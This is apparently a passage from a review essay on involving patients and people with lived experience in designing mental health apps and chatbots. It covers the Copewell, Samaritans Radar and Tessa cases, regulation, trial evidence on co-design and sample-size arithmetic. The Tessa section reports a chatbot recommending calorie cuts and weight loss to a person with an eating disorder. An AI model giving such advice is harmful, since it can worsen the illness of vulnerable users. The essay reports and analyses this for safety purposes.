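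Users of Copewell, a wellness app, talk to chatbots without a clinician present. The app estimates how pleasant and energetic a user's mood is, then assigns one of four chatbots, such as a calming one for someone who is anxious. Another program monitors every conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it finds any, it interrupts the chatbot and sends a message with a fixed structure that acknowledges the user's distress and lists crisis services in their country. No person takes over unless the user contacts one.

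A small group of mental health practitioners in Turkey, the European Union and Singapore reviewed sample conversations and commented on the design of Copewell, an app then in development (Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng, 2026). They saw the gap between therapy sessions as the time when patients most lacked support, so the developers presented the app as a supplement to therapy. The practitioners also advised that a crisis message should acknowledge the person's feelings before referring them elsewhere, and the developers changed the message to do so.

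Ten early users commented through a dedicated feedback channel. They wanted help with relationships, social confidence and stress at work, and material from sources they could trust. The developers responded by adding topics. Users therefore mainly influenced the app's other content, while practitioners influenced its response to a crisis. Yenikent and colleagues report no comments from users on the crisis message, although users would receive it.

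The practitioners' advice also led to a planned view that would show therapists how clients use the app between sessions. Copewell currently promises that only the user and the AI system can see what the user discloses. People who signed up on that basis may not want their therapist to see their disclosures, so the developers should ask each user for consent again before turning on the new view.

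Yenikent and colleagues call their findings formative, meaning they helped shape the design but do not show whether the app works. The consultations were informal, there were few users, and the company ran its own safety tests.

The safety tests are also less reassuring than their headline result. Copewell recognised all 30 crisis cases, but a system that missed one in ten would still recognise all 30 about 4 per cent of the time. It also tended to treat exaggerated expressions of frustration as a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with the report that every escalation was appropriate.

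### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched Radar on 29 October 2014. People who signed up received an email when someone they followed on Twitter posted words that suggested distress. The email linked to the tweet and offered advice on how to help. Nobody asked the people whose tweets Radar scanned, or told them about it. ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reports that they could opt out by messaging the charity, but they first had to find out that Radar existed.

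Many people had been involved beforehand. Samaritans (2014) credited the digital agency Jam and academic experts, and Twitter's head of safety outreach praised the app. Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014) reports that a team there had used machine learning to compile a list of words and phrases associated with suicidal thoughts. According to The Drum's *Samaritans continues to defend Radar Twitter app after backlash over safety concerns* (2014), the charity also said that young people with mental health problems and its own volunteers had tested the app.

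Twitter users, including people with mental health problems, objected within days. They feared that bullies could sign up to learn when a target was at their lowest. They also expected people in distress to censor their tweets and lose a place where they found support. By 5 November a petition by the activist Adrian Short had more than 1,000 signatures, according to The Journal (2014). Samaritans at first defended Radar and consulted lawyers, then suspended it on 7 November, nine days after the launch. The charity closed Radar permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data.

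The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had written to the charity in December 2014, while Radar was suspended. In the letter, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full, the regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with data protection law. It rejected Samaritans' argument that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, partly on the grounds that an alert from a respected suicide charity gives a tweet a weight it did not have before. It also cited media reports that only 4 per cent of alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for each correct one. However, it knew of no complaint showing that anyone had been harmed in the short time Radar was running.

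Involving different people earlier could plausibly have prevented the launch. According to the regulator, most of the testers had some connection with the project, and many wanted it to succeed. The project also focused on the people who would receive alerts, but the strongest objections came from the people the alerts would be about. They could object without technical knowledge once they had a description of what Radar did. An independent panel of people who tweeted about their own distress would probably have raised the same objections quickly.

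It is less certain that the charity would have listened, because it defended the app for several days after the public objected. It later acknowledged that it had to "consult even more widely". Wider consultation would have helped only if the panel could have delayed or stopped the launch.

### Tessa

The chatbot Tessa gave bad advice after its owners changed it. Researchers built it to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of a rule-based version for adult women at risk. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the work, told Michigan Public (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023) that her team had written all the replies in advance because AI was not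 ready for these users.

Some replies were still unsuitable. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was purely rule-based and describes a user who wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities.

NEDA offered Tessa on its website from February 2022, according to VentureBeat, and the company Cass operated it. That year Cass added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass's chief executive told Michigan Public that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have agreed to it.

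The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation. Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over crisps, advice that can reinforce the anxious sorting of foods into good and bad. The text soon disappeared. Cass said it was pre-written, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied her team had written it.

In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell said the advice "might sound benign to the general listener" but would feed an eating disorder. She posted about the conversation on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots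 but seven months after Ostroff's complaint.

Involving more patients in the original design probably could not have prevented this, because they would have been reviewing a different chatbot. People with experience of eating disorders could have tested the new version, and Maxwell found the problem in one conversation. NEDA would also have needed a contract requiring Cass to announce each change and wait for approval. After Ostroff's complaint, it would have been sensible to test Tessa's replies about food more widely, whoever had written the offending text.

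NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, which tens of thousands of people used each year, while it was promoting Tessa. Its chief executive had told helpline volunteers in March that the charity would "begin to pivot" to the chatbot, though she later said the two decisions were separate. When Tessa went offline, Ostroff asked what would happen to the people who had relied on the helpline. A service that keeps a human alternative open can withdraw a faulty tool without leaving users with less help than before.

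### Complaints, incident logs and audits

Publicity did much to get both tools withdrawn, but the people who attracted it had advantages that most patients lack. Maxwell worked in the field and Short was an experienced campaigner. A patient who receives one frightening reply may have no audience, and may not want to describe her illness in public to find one.

A complaints procedure can give a patient some of the same power if complaints reach a named person who can switch the tool off. She should receive a reply by a fixed date and be able to complain to someone outside her own clinic, in case she fears it will affect her treatment. People who do not use a tool but whose data it collects need the same right, as the critics of Radar did, since they had no account with it.

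Records matter when several organisations run a tool together. Cass says that NEDA reported another faulty answer from Tessa in early 2023, but NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident Cass meant. A shared log of each incident's date, reply, software version and the action taken would have settled this. It would also have given NEDA a list of earlier failures to consider before promoting Tessa more heavily.

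An outside audit can look beyond individual complaints, but users benefit fully only if they can read it. The regulator's letter about Radar became public after Information Rights and Wrongs requested it under freedom of information law, a request the regulator at first refused. Such laws mostly cover public bodies, so a patient usually cannot use them to obtain a private company's audit. Companies such as OpenAI also choose which measurements from real use of their chatbots to publish.

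### Legal requirements and quality marks

Attoe, Szekely and colleagues (2026) write in *The Mental Health Technology Assessment of Quality (MTAQ)* that digital mental health tools marketed to British consumers are "entirely unregulated", unlike those used within healthcare. That goes too far, since data protection law applied even to a free app like Radar. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and on which later British law is based, requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data beforehand and to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". This comes close to a legal duty to consult, but the wording leaves organisations room to decide that consultation is not appropriate.

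California's law on companion chatbots gives users a more direct remedy. As enacted in 2025, it lets people sue if a violation injures them. It also requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services, but does not require them to involve those users in writing the crisis messages.

MTAQ, a framework that Attoe and colleagues developed at a London mental health trust and several universities, includes questions about involvement. They surveyed 309 people, of whom 197 were service users, relatives or members of the public. In follow-up discussions, which 101 people joined, participants did not have to say whether they were patients or professionals. The researchers hoped this would reduce differences in power.

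Under the framework, people with lived experience should take part in design, testing and later improvements. The framework also covers privacy and scientific evidence. Developers should appoint a safety officer, keep formal risk logs and explain clearly how they record and address bad experiences. In the survey, service users rated the involvement of people with lived experience 4.05 out of 5 for importance to a tool's effectiveness, slightly below relevant content at 4.30.

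Public app ratings often cannot show whether patients helped design a tool, because the raters have no access to that information. Under MTAQ, developers collect the evidence and experts review and score it. A developer could still document workshops that changed nothing, so assessors should ask which decisions participants altered and which of their objections the team rejected.

A tool that passes receives a quality mark and a published notice giving the version assessed and the date by which it needs reassessment. A mark for the rule-based Tessa would therefore not have covered the version that generated its own answers, but users would have known this only if Cass had disclosed the upgrade. Because the mark is voluntary, the main sanction is withholding it. Attoe and colleagues have not yet tested MTAQ in practice.

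## Whether involvement improves safety, use and symptoms

The service users surveyed by Attoe and colleagues thought that involving people with lived experience helps make a tool effective. Testing that belief requires separate evidence on whether involvement changes a tool's design, increases its use and improves its users' health. A change in design may not increase use, and people can enjoy using an app for months without their depression improving.

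Nearly all the evidence comes from in-person programmes and from websites and apps whose content people wrote in advance, not from tools that use machine learning. Some of it applies to chatbots. The effect of involvement is hard to isolate for the same reasons, and a person too exhausted to open an app will probably not open a chatbot either. The size of any effect may differ, though, because a language model trained on a patient's correction may apply it in one conversation and not in another, whereas every reader of a website sees the page that patients rewrote.

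The machine learning studies do not show whether involvement improves safety, use or symptoms. Therabot's trial did not compare it with a version built without clinicians, and Beikzadeh and colleagues measured how raters and GPT-5 judged replies, not whether the replies made anyone feel better.

### Changes to the design

*Engagement of people with lived experience in the design and development* (Fisher, Jervis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 studies of digital mental health interventions that people with lived experience, a term that here includes carers, helped develop. It grades each study on a scale much like the four levels from consult to lead. Researchers consulted people in 26 studies, involved them in 13 and collaborated with them in 4. People with lived experience led none. The numbers add up to more than 29 because 13 studies used more than one level, typically consulting people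 at one stage and involving them more closely at another.

Researchers also reported changes to the tool in 26 of the 29 studies. Some simplified the language or removed jargon. Others adapted examples to a particular culture, added a crisis plan, let users personalise more features, or built coaching into the programme.

This is good evidence that involvement can change a design, but it does not show how much patients contributed. In 21 studies the researchers also consulted professionals, and Fisher and colleagues usually could not tell whose suggestion led to which change, or who decided to adopt it. Selection also partly explains the high proportion. Fisher and colleagues excluded 399 papers that described no involvement beyond ordinary research participation, and a team that consulted patients but changed nothing has little reason to report the consultation.

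The changes that participants asked for may not have improved the tools. Eighteen teams credited involvement with benefits such as greater relevance or credibility, but these were the researchers' own impressions. No team measured its tool before and after those changes, and no study compared tools built with and without people with lived experience.

*Co-producing digital mental health interventions* (Brotherdale, Berry and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for 24 mental health apps. Developers rarely worked with users at every stage, and the benefit they reported was an app that users found acceptable and culturally sensitive. This is evidence about how well an app suits its users' needs, language and circumstances, but an app can do that and still have no effect on symptoms.

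### Whether people use the tool more

Involving patients in design could increase use, because people give up on apps that are confusing, irrelevant or patronising, and patients can point out these faults. Fisher and colleagues found that ratings for ease of use and satisfaction were mostly high, and that in several studies people completed most of a programme. In one study, few people took up the tool, although those who did liked it. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether these tools would have done worse if patients had not helped design them.

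*Improving Adherence to Web-Based and Mobile Technologies for People With Psychosis* reviewed 20 studies, only 3 of which described how service users had helped to develop or pilot the tool. One was a more direct test of involvement. People used an app for a week, then told the researchers in long interviews what to improve. After the researchers made the changes, use rose two- to threefold in the second week. But people who have just spent an hour explaining how to improve an app have a reason to open it again, whether or not the new version is better. A second group, interviewed in the same way but given the old version, would have separated the effect of the changes from that of the interviews.

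*Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* (Smith, Ward and colleagues, 2025) reports the consensus of an international group of researchers, clinicians and people with lived experience. The group expected involvement to increase use and so improve outcomes, but concluded that direct evidence was still lacking. It also cited a review in which use of unguided programmes was about four times as high in trials as in ordinary life. Trial participants get reminders, assessments and contact with researchers, so a co-designed app that does well in a trial may still lose most of its users afterwards.

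On average, people who use digital interventions more also improve more. *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* (Gan, McGillivray and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from randomised trials and found a correlation of 0.24 between use and improvement. By that figure, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have improved by 0.24 standard deviations more than the average user. Part of the correlation may arise because people whose depression lifts find it easier to keep up with a programme. More use does not guarantee better health, and some people stop because they have recovered or learned what they needed.

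The correlation of 0.24 gives a rough upper limit on how much involvement could improve symptoms through use alone. If involvement raised use by 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a considerable success, and the whole correlation reflected the effect of use on health, symptoms would improve by 0.4 × 0.24, or about 0.1 standard deviations. Involvement could also help in other ways, such as by improving the advice itself, but a small benefit of about 0.1 standard deviations is a realistic one to look for.

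### Whether people join a trial

Researchers have tested more rigorously whether involvement helps to recruit people to clinical trials. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, pooled studies from across medicine and found that involving patients or the public multiplied the odds of enrolment by 1.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 10 per cent of the people invited would have joined anyway, about 11.4 per cent would join with involvement. In an exploratory comparison, the gain appeared larger when the people involved had the condition under study. Other changes the researchers made at the same time may also have contributed.

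In *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment*, Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues (2016) tested whether telling patients about the involvement helped a mental health trial in England recruit. They randomly assigned 34 community mental health teams to two groups and sent more than 8,000 invitations to the teams' patients, who had severe mental illness. In one group, patients also received a leaflet explaining that patients had helped with the research. About 4 per cent of those who got the leaflet joined, against 5.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. If involvement helps recruitment, it probably does so by changing what people have to do in a trial or how researchers approach them. A company may therefore not attract more users by advertising its chatbot as "designed with patients".

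### Workplace programmes and the evidence ratio

The largest comparison of symptoms comes from workplaces. *Optimizing Workplace Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Stratton, Morris and colleagues, 2025) combined 81 randomised trials of 98 digital interventions, with about 25,500 employees. On average, the programmes reduced depression, anxiety and stress by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small benefit. The researchers also examined which characteristics went with larger effects, including design by mental health experts and co-design with people with lived experience.

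The analysis used a Bayesian model, which gives a probability to every possible size of effect. Negative numbers mean benefit, because a good programme lowers symptom scores. The abstract gives the average effect on depression as 0.167, with an interval from −0.31 to −0.03. A positive average would mean that the programmes made people worse, but an average cannot lie outside its own interval, so the abstract has dropped a minus sign.

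To summarise the evidence about each characteristic, Stratton and colleagues divide the probability that it helps by the probability that it does the opposite:

evidence ratio = P(effect < 0) / P(effect > 0)

The probability that co-design had a benefit for stress was 9 per cent, so the ratio is 0.09 / 0.91, or about 0.10. A ratio of 1 means that benefit and its opposite are equally likely. Stratton and colleagues call a ratio above 3 moderate evidence of benefit and one above 10 strong evidence.

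| Outcome | Co-designed programmes | Ratio for co-design | Ratio for expert design | Ratio for support from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 8 | 0.10 | 25.67 | 3.96 |
| Depression | 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 5.79 |
| Anxiety | 5 | 0.50 | 1.23 | 10.56 |

Stratton and colleagues report that co-design had no added benefit. For stress, the result is worse than that on their own scale, since a ratio of 0.10 means a smaller effect with co-design is about ten times as likely as a larger one. The co-designed programmes reduced stress by an estimated 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, a difference larger than the average programme's entire effect. But this estimate is based on 8 programmes, and its interval runs from 0.06 better to 0.50 worse, so it would be rash to conclude that involving patients made the programmes worse.

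The ratio of 25.67 for expert design deserves similar caution. Stratton and colleagues made 51 comparisons across the three outcomes, on characteristics ranging from therapeutic approach to reminder texts. Even if none of these characteristics had any effect, about two of the 51 comparisons would reach a ratio this high by chance, and two did. Expert design also showed no clear benefit for depression or anxiety. The category includes programmes designed by psychology students as well as psychiatrists. A programme could also count as both expert-designed and co-designed, so the table does not compare design by professionals with design by patients.

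Support from a person, such as messages from an online coach, is the only design characteristic in the table with a ratio above 3 for all three outcomes. Similarly, in a summary of research on public health programmes for disadvantaged groups, published by the Better Care Playbook, programmes in which community members helped to deliver the service did better than those in which they helped to design or evaluate it. Neither finding comes from a direct test, but together they suggest that a team choosing between a design panel and peer workers to support users, with money for only one of the two, should at least consider the peer workers.

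### Programmes that meet in person

Greene Barker, O'Higgins and colleagues (2024) pooled trials of co-designed mental health programmes without a digital component. They found 20 studies, of which only 3 used the word "co-design". Eleven were described as community-based participatory research, in which researchers and a community share the work of a project. The average benefit was 0.5 standard deviations for depression and 0.12 for anxiety, but neither was statistically significant.

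The abstract gives the 95 per cent interval for depression as −0.8 to 1.08, which should almost certainly be −0.08 to 1.08. An interval of this kind should be centred on the estimate, which is 0.5. The printed interval has its midpoint at 0.14, while the corrected one is centred on exactly 0.5 and roughly matches the reported p-value of 0.08. The printed interval would allow for serious harm, but the corrected one ranges from a trivial harm to a very large benefit. Greene Barker and colleagues rate their confidence in the estimates as low, partly because most of the studies were too small to detect a difference between groups.

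Other reviews of participatory programmes are more favourable. Anieto, Dall and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of co-created lifestyle interventions in improving health behaviour*, found that programmes for adults with long-term physical illnesses improved mental health by 0.19 standard deviations after six months or more. Halvorsrud (2019) reports that projects in which people outside universities helped at more than one stage had significantly better mental health outcomes, which suggests that sustained involvement may matter more than a single consultation. Equally, teams with the time and money to keep people involved may also have run better programmes.

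All these reviews have the same weakness. Each trial compared a co-designed programme with something entirely different, such as usual care. If the programme did better, the cause might have been the exercises, the coach or the weekly company of other people, and any of these might have worked just as well without co-design.

*Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement, Nutrition, and Sleep* compares success rates for 38 programmes outside mental health. Of the 24 that reported some form of co-design or consultation with parents, 16 (67 per cent) showed some evidence of effectiveness, compared with 10 (71 per cent) of the 14 that reported no such involvement. With so few programmes, the true success rate with co-design or consultation could be anywhere from about 35 percentage points lower to 25 points higher than without it.

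### A programme built with carers

The trial of COPe-support, an online programme for carers of a relative or friend with psychosis, is a useful example because the involvement was unusually thorough and the trial was large. The programme's developers worked with people who had experience of psychosis or of caring. Another 24 carers commented on prototypes, and 20 tested whether the programme was easy to use. The finished version had information on psychosis and on carers' own wellbeing, a forum for talking to other carers, and a forum where carers could question 14 experts, including people who used mental health services. Eight of the 14 members of the group that oversaw the trial were patients, carers or others with a stake in it, and the group helped to choose what the trial would measure.

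Sin, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of digital psychoeducation and peer support on the mental health*, randomly assigned 407 carers in England to COPe-support or to a plain website of links and resources. After 20 weeks, the COPe-support group scored 0.37 points higher (interval −1.14 to 1.88) on a wellbeing questionnaire that runs from 14 to 70 points, where 3 points is the smallest difference that matters to people. Because the whole interval lies below 3, the trial is fairly strong evidence that offering COPe-support did not improve carers' wellbeing by a worthwhile amount compared with the plain website. The only significant gain was in knowledge about mental health, after 40 weeks.

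Low use may be part of the reason. Sin and colleagues advised carers to spend half an hour a week on the programme for 20 weeks, or ten hours in all, but the typical carer logged in four times and spent about 70 minutes on it. Involvement had made the programme easy for testers to use, but carers still did not find time for it, and nearly a third of them were providing at least 50 hours of care a week. Carers who used the programme more seemed to benefit slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

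The result counts against the assumption that a thoroughly co-designed tool will work, but the trial provides little evidence about what co-design added. The comparison website had the same layout as COPe-support and contained its section of resources for carers, so both groups received some of the co-designed material. Nobody built a version of COPe-support without involving carers, and such a version might have done worse.

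### Why null results do not settle the matter

The simplest problem is the small number of co-designed tools. Stratton and colleagues had five for anxiety, and their estimate is compatible with co-design making a programme anywhere from 0.27 standard deviations better to 0.49 worse. That is too imprecise to detect a benefit of 0.1.

Their coding also relied on what each paper or trial registration mentioned, as they acknowledge. Trial papers are short, and a sentence about a patient panel is easy to cut. If co-design truly improves a programme by 0.1 standard deviations, and a third of the programmes coded as "not co-designed" had involved patients, those programmes would raise their group's average by 0.033 and reduce the apparent benefit of co-design to 0.067. Unreported involvement of this kind can hide a benefit but cannot turn it into a disadvantage, so it does not explain the result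 for stress.

Confounding can make co-design look worse or better than it is. It could look worse because teams may be more likely to involve patients when they are building for people whom other programmes have failed, and those people may be harder to help. Teams that care about involvement may also set themselves a stricter test, as Sin and colleagues did when they compared COPe-support with a good website rather than a waiting list. Co-design could look better because teams that involve patients may have more money or time, or take more care over detail. Stratton and colleagues could adjust for employees' age and gender, the country and the industry, but not for a team's skill.

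Most of the teams in the review by Fisher and colleagues consulted people without giving them a share in the decisions. If a focus group changes only the colour scheme and the wording of a few exercises, neither advocates nor sceptics should expect a measurable effect on depression. But advocates who explain null results this way must accept that the same argument removes the support for most of the participation that teams now practise. Otherwise they could dismiss every disappointing trial as not real co-design, and no trial could ever show that co-design had failed.

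### Trials that tested participation itself

Researchers have randomised participation in a few trials of services. The most relevant is Community Partners in Care, a study of depression care in under-resourced communities in the United States. According to *Community Interventions to Promote Mental Health and Social Equity*, the study included 95 programmes across clinics, addiction services, homeless services and other community settings, such as churches and centres for older people. It compared agencies that planned together how to introduce proven depression care with agencies that each received support on their own. A 2015 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found it was the only high-quality study of what this kind of community planning adds.

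*Community Engagement and Planning (CEP) to Address Depression Disparities*, a summary by the US institute for minority health (NIMHD), reports that joint planning did more than the comparison approach for clients' mental health-related quality of life, physical activity, homelessness and hospital stays. Both groups used the same depression care toolkits, so the planning is a plausible cause of the difference. But the planners were mostly organisations, not individual patients, and they decided how to deliver care rather than designing a tool.

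In the CORE study in Victoria, Australia, people with severe mental illness, carers and staff identified what was going well in a community mental health service and what needed to change, then worked out solutions together (*Advancing engagement methods for trials*). The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every service eventually took part but at different times, so that the researchers could compare periods before and after co-design. *The CORE study* (Palmer, Chondros and colleagues, 2021) measured the personal recovery of 287 service users with a questionnaire and found no benefit. Scores averaged about 85 points in both periods. The adjusted difference of 1.7 points in favour of the period before co-design could be due to chance.

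These two trials are the best available evidence that researchers can randomise participation, but their results conflict. In both, the participants changed a service, where staff shortages or old habits can stop a good plan from reaching patients. With software, the design a panel agreed on reaches every user, so a trial of a co-designed tool would be a cleaner test.

### The missing trial

A trial of involvement's effect would compare two versions of the same tool, one that people with lived experience helped to build and one built without them. *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research* found no test of this effect in its field and calls for trials that vary the level of participation. The same design would suit mental health.

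A trial of a support chatbot could compare two versions built from the same language model. For one version, a panel of patients, carers and clinicians would write the behaviour guideline, choose the example replies and decide how the chatbot should respond to a crisis. For the other, clinicians and engineers would do this work without patients or carers. The second team should have the same budget and hours as the panel, and could spend them on further expert review. Otherwise, a better result for the panel's version might come from the extra work. Neither users nor the people who assess outcomes should know which version each user has.

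The number of users depends on the difference that the trial is meant to detect. With two equal groups, a conventional 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is:

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations. The COPe-support trial provides a check on the formula. Sin and colleagues wanted to detect a difference of 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 9, so *d* was 0.33 and the formula gives about 142 people per group, or 284 in all. Allowing for a fifth of them to drop out raises the total to about 355, and they planned for 360.

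| Difference to detect | Users per group | Total, if a fifth drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (COPe-support) | 142 | 355 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 983 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,925 |

The last row is the relevant one because the average workplace programme had an effect of only about 0.2 against its comparison group, and the difference between two versions of one programme is likely to be smaller. The estimate based on use also came to about 0.1. The workplace trials had about 315 participants on average, and the Therabot trial had 210. Trials of that size would almost certainly miss a real benefit that small, and researchers might then report that involvement does not work.

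Even 1,570 users per group would not be enough to answer the general question, because the trial would have compared the work of a single panel with that of a single expert team. If the panel's chatbot did better, the panel might have included one exceptionally perceptive member. To learn about involvement in general, the researchers would need many panels and many expert teams, each producing its own version. The uncertainty in the result then has two sources:

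variance of the difference = 2*τ*² / *k* + 2 / *n*

Here *k* is the number of teams and *n* the number of users in each group, and *τ* is how much the effect varies between chatbots from different teams in the same group. If *τ* is 0.1 standard deviations, a trial with fewer than 16 teams per group could not reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, however many users it had. With 32 teams per group, it would need about 3,100 users per group, or nearly 100 for each chatbot.

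Machine learning makes participation easier to study in one respect, because a panel can change how a model behaves by rewriting its system prompt, without engineers having to train a new model each time. Producing 64 versions of a chatbot may therefore be affordable, whereas 64 versions of a website would be far too expensive. But the system prompt is only one of the things patients could influence, and a trial restricted to prompts would not show what happens when patients decide what the tool is for.

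Some people will object that the trial denies patients a say in half of the chatbots. Those who regard participation as a right may see no reason to run it, because they think no result could justify leaving patients out. But patients can help to lead the trial without joining the expert teams. For example, they could choose the outcomes, and might value being able to return to work more than a lower score on a symptom questionnaire. They could also decide beforehand how large a benefit would justify involving patients, and what they would conclude if there were no benefit.

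### Whether safety can be an outcome

Serious harms are hard to study because they are rare. No participant in the COPe-support trial reported an adverse event, and the only recorded problems were with logging in or getting access. Even if none of 204 people are harmed, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 204, or about 1.5 per cent. If a health service offered the programme to 100,000 carers, that rate would mean 1,500 people harmed.

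Comparing two versions of a tool is harder still. Suppose that a chatbot built by experts alone causes serious harm to 1 user in 1,000, and that involving patients halves the rate. The number of users needed in each group is:

7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

With *p₁* at 0.001 and *p₂* at 0.0005, each group would need about 47,000 people. Even for a harm that affects 1 user in 100, each would need about 4,700. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the chatbot causes every harm. Some people in distress will attempt suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and these attempts would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

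A trial can measure the more common harms if researchers ask about them. Smith and colleagues list poor reporting of adverse events among the main problems in digital mental health research. Some people's symptoms get worse during a programme, and others end up ashamed, frightened or less willing to seek help. One study in the review by Fisher and colleagues recorded increases in stress and anxiety among users of a co-designed tool, but it had no control group, so the tool may not have been the cause. A questionnaire that covers only symptoms would miss someone who felt humiliated and never sought help again. Patients are well placed to say which of these experiences researchers should ask about.

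Researchers can also count dangerous replies instead of injured people. At VERA-MH's price of roughly a dollar per conversation, 47,000 simulated conversations for each group would cost less than many clinical trials spend on recruitment. Clinicians and patients could then review the replies that the automated judge flagged, without knowing which version produced each one. This would show whether involvement reduces the replies that people consider dangerous, but not whether fewer people come to harm. Simulated patients may also not bring out the failures that real ones do.

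Researchers could also measure how quickly teams correct faults, which does not depend on rare events. They could plant the same known faults in every version, such as advice to cut calories given to a user with an eating disorder, and record how long each team takes to find and fix them in a closed test with simulated users. Teams that include patients may or may not be quicker to recognise such replies as harmful. If the difference is large, a few dozen teams might be enough to detect it.
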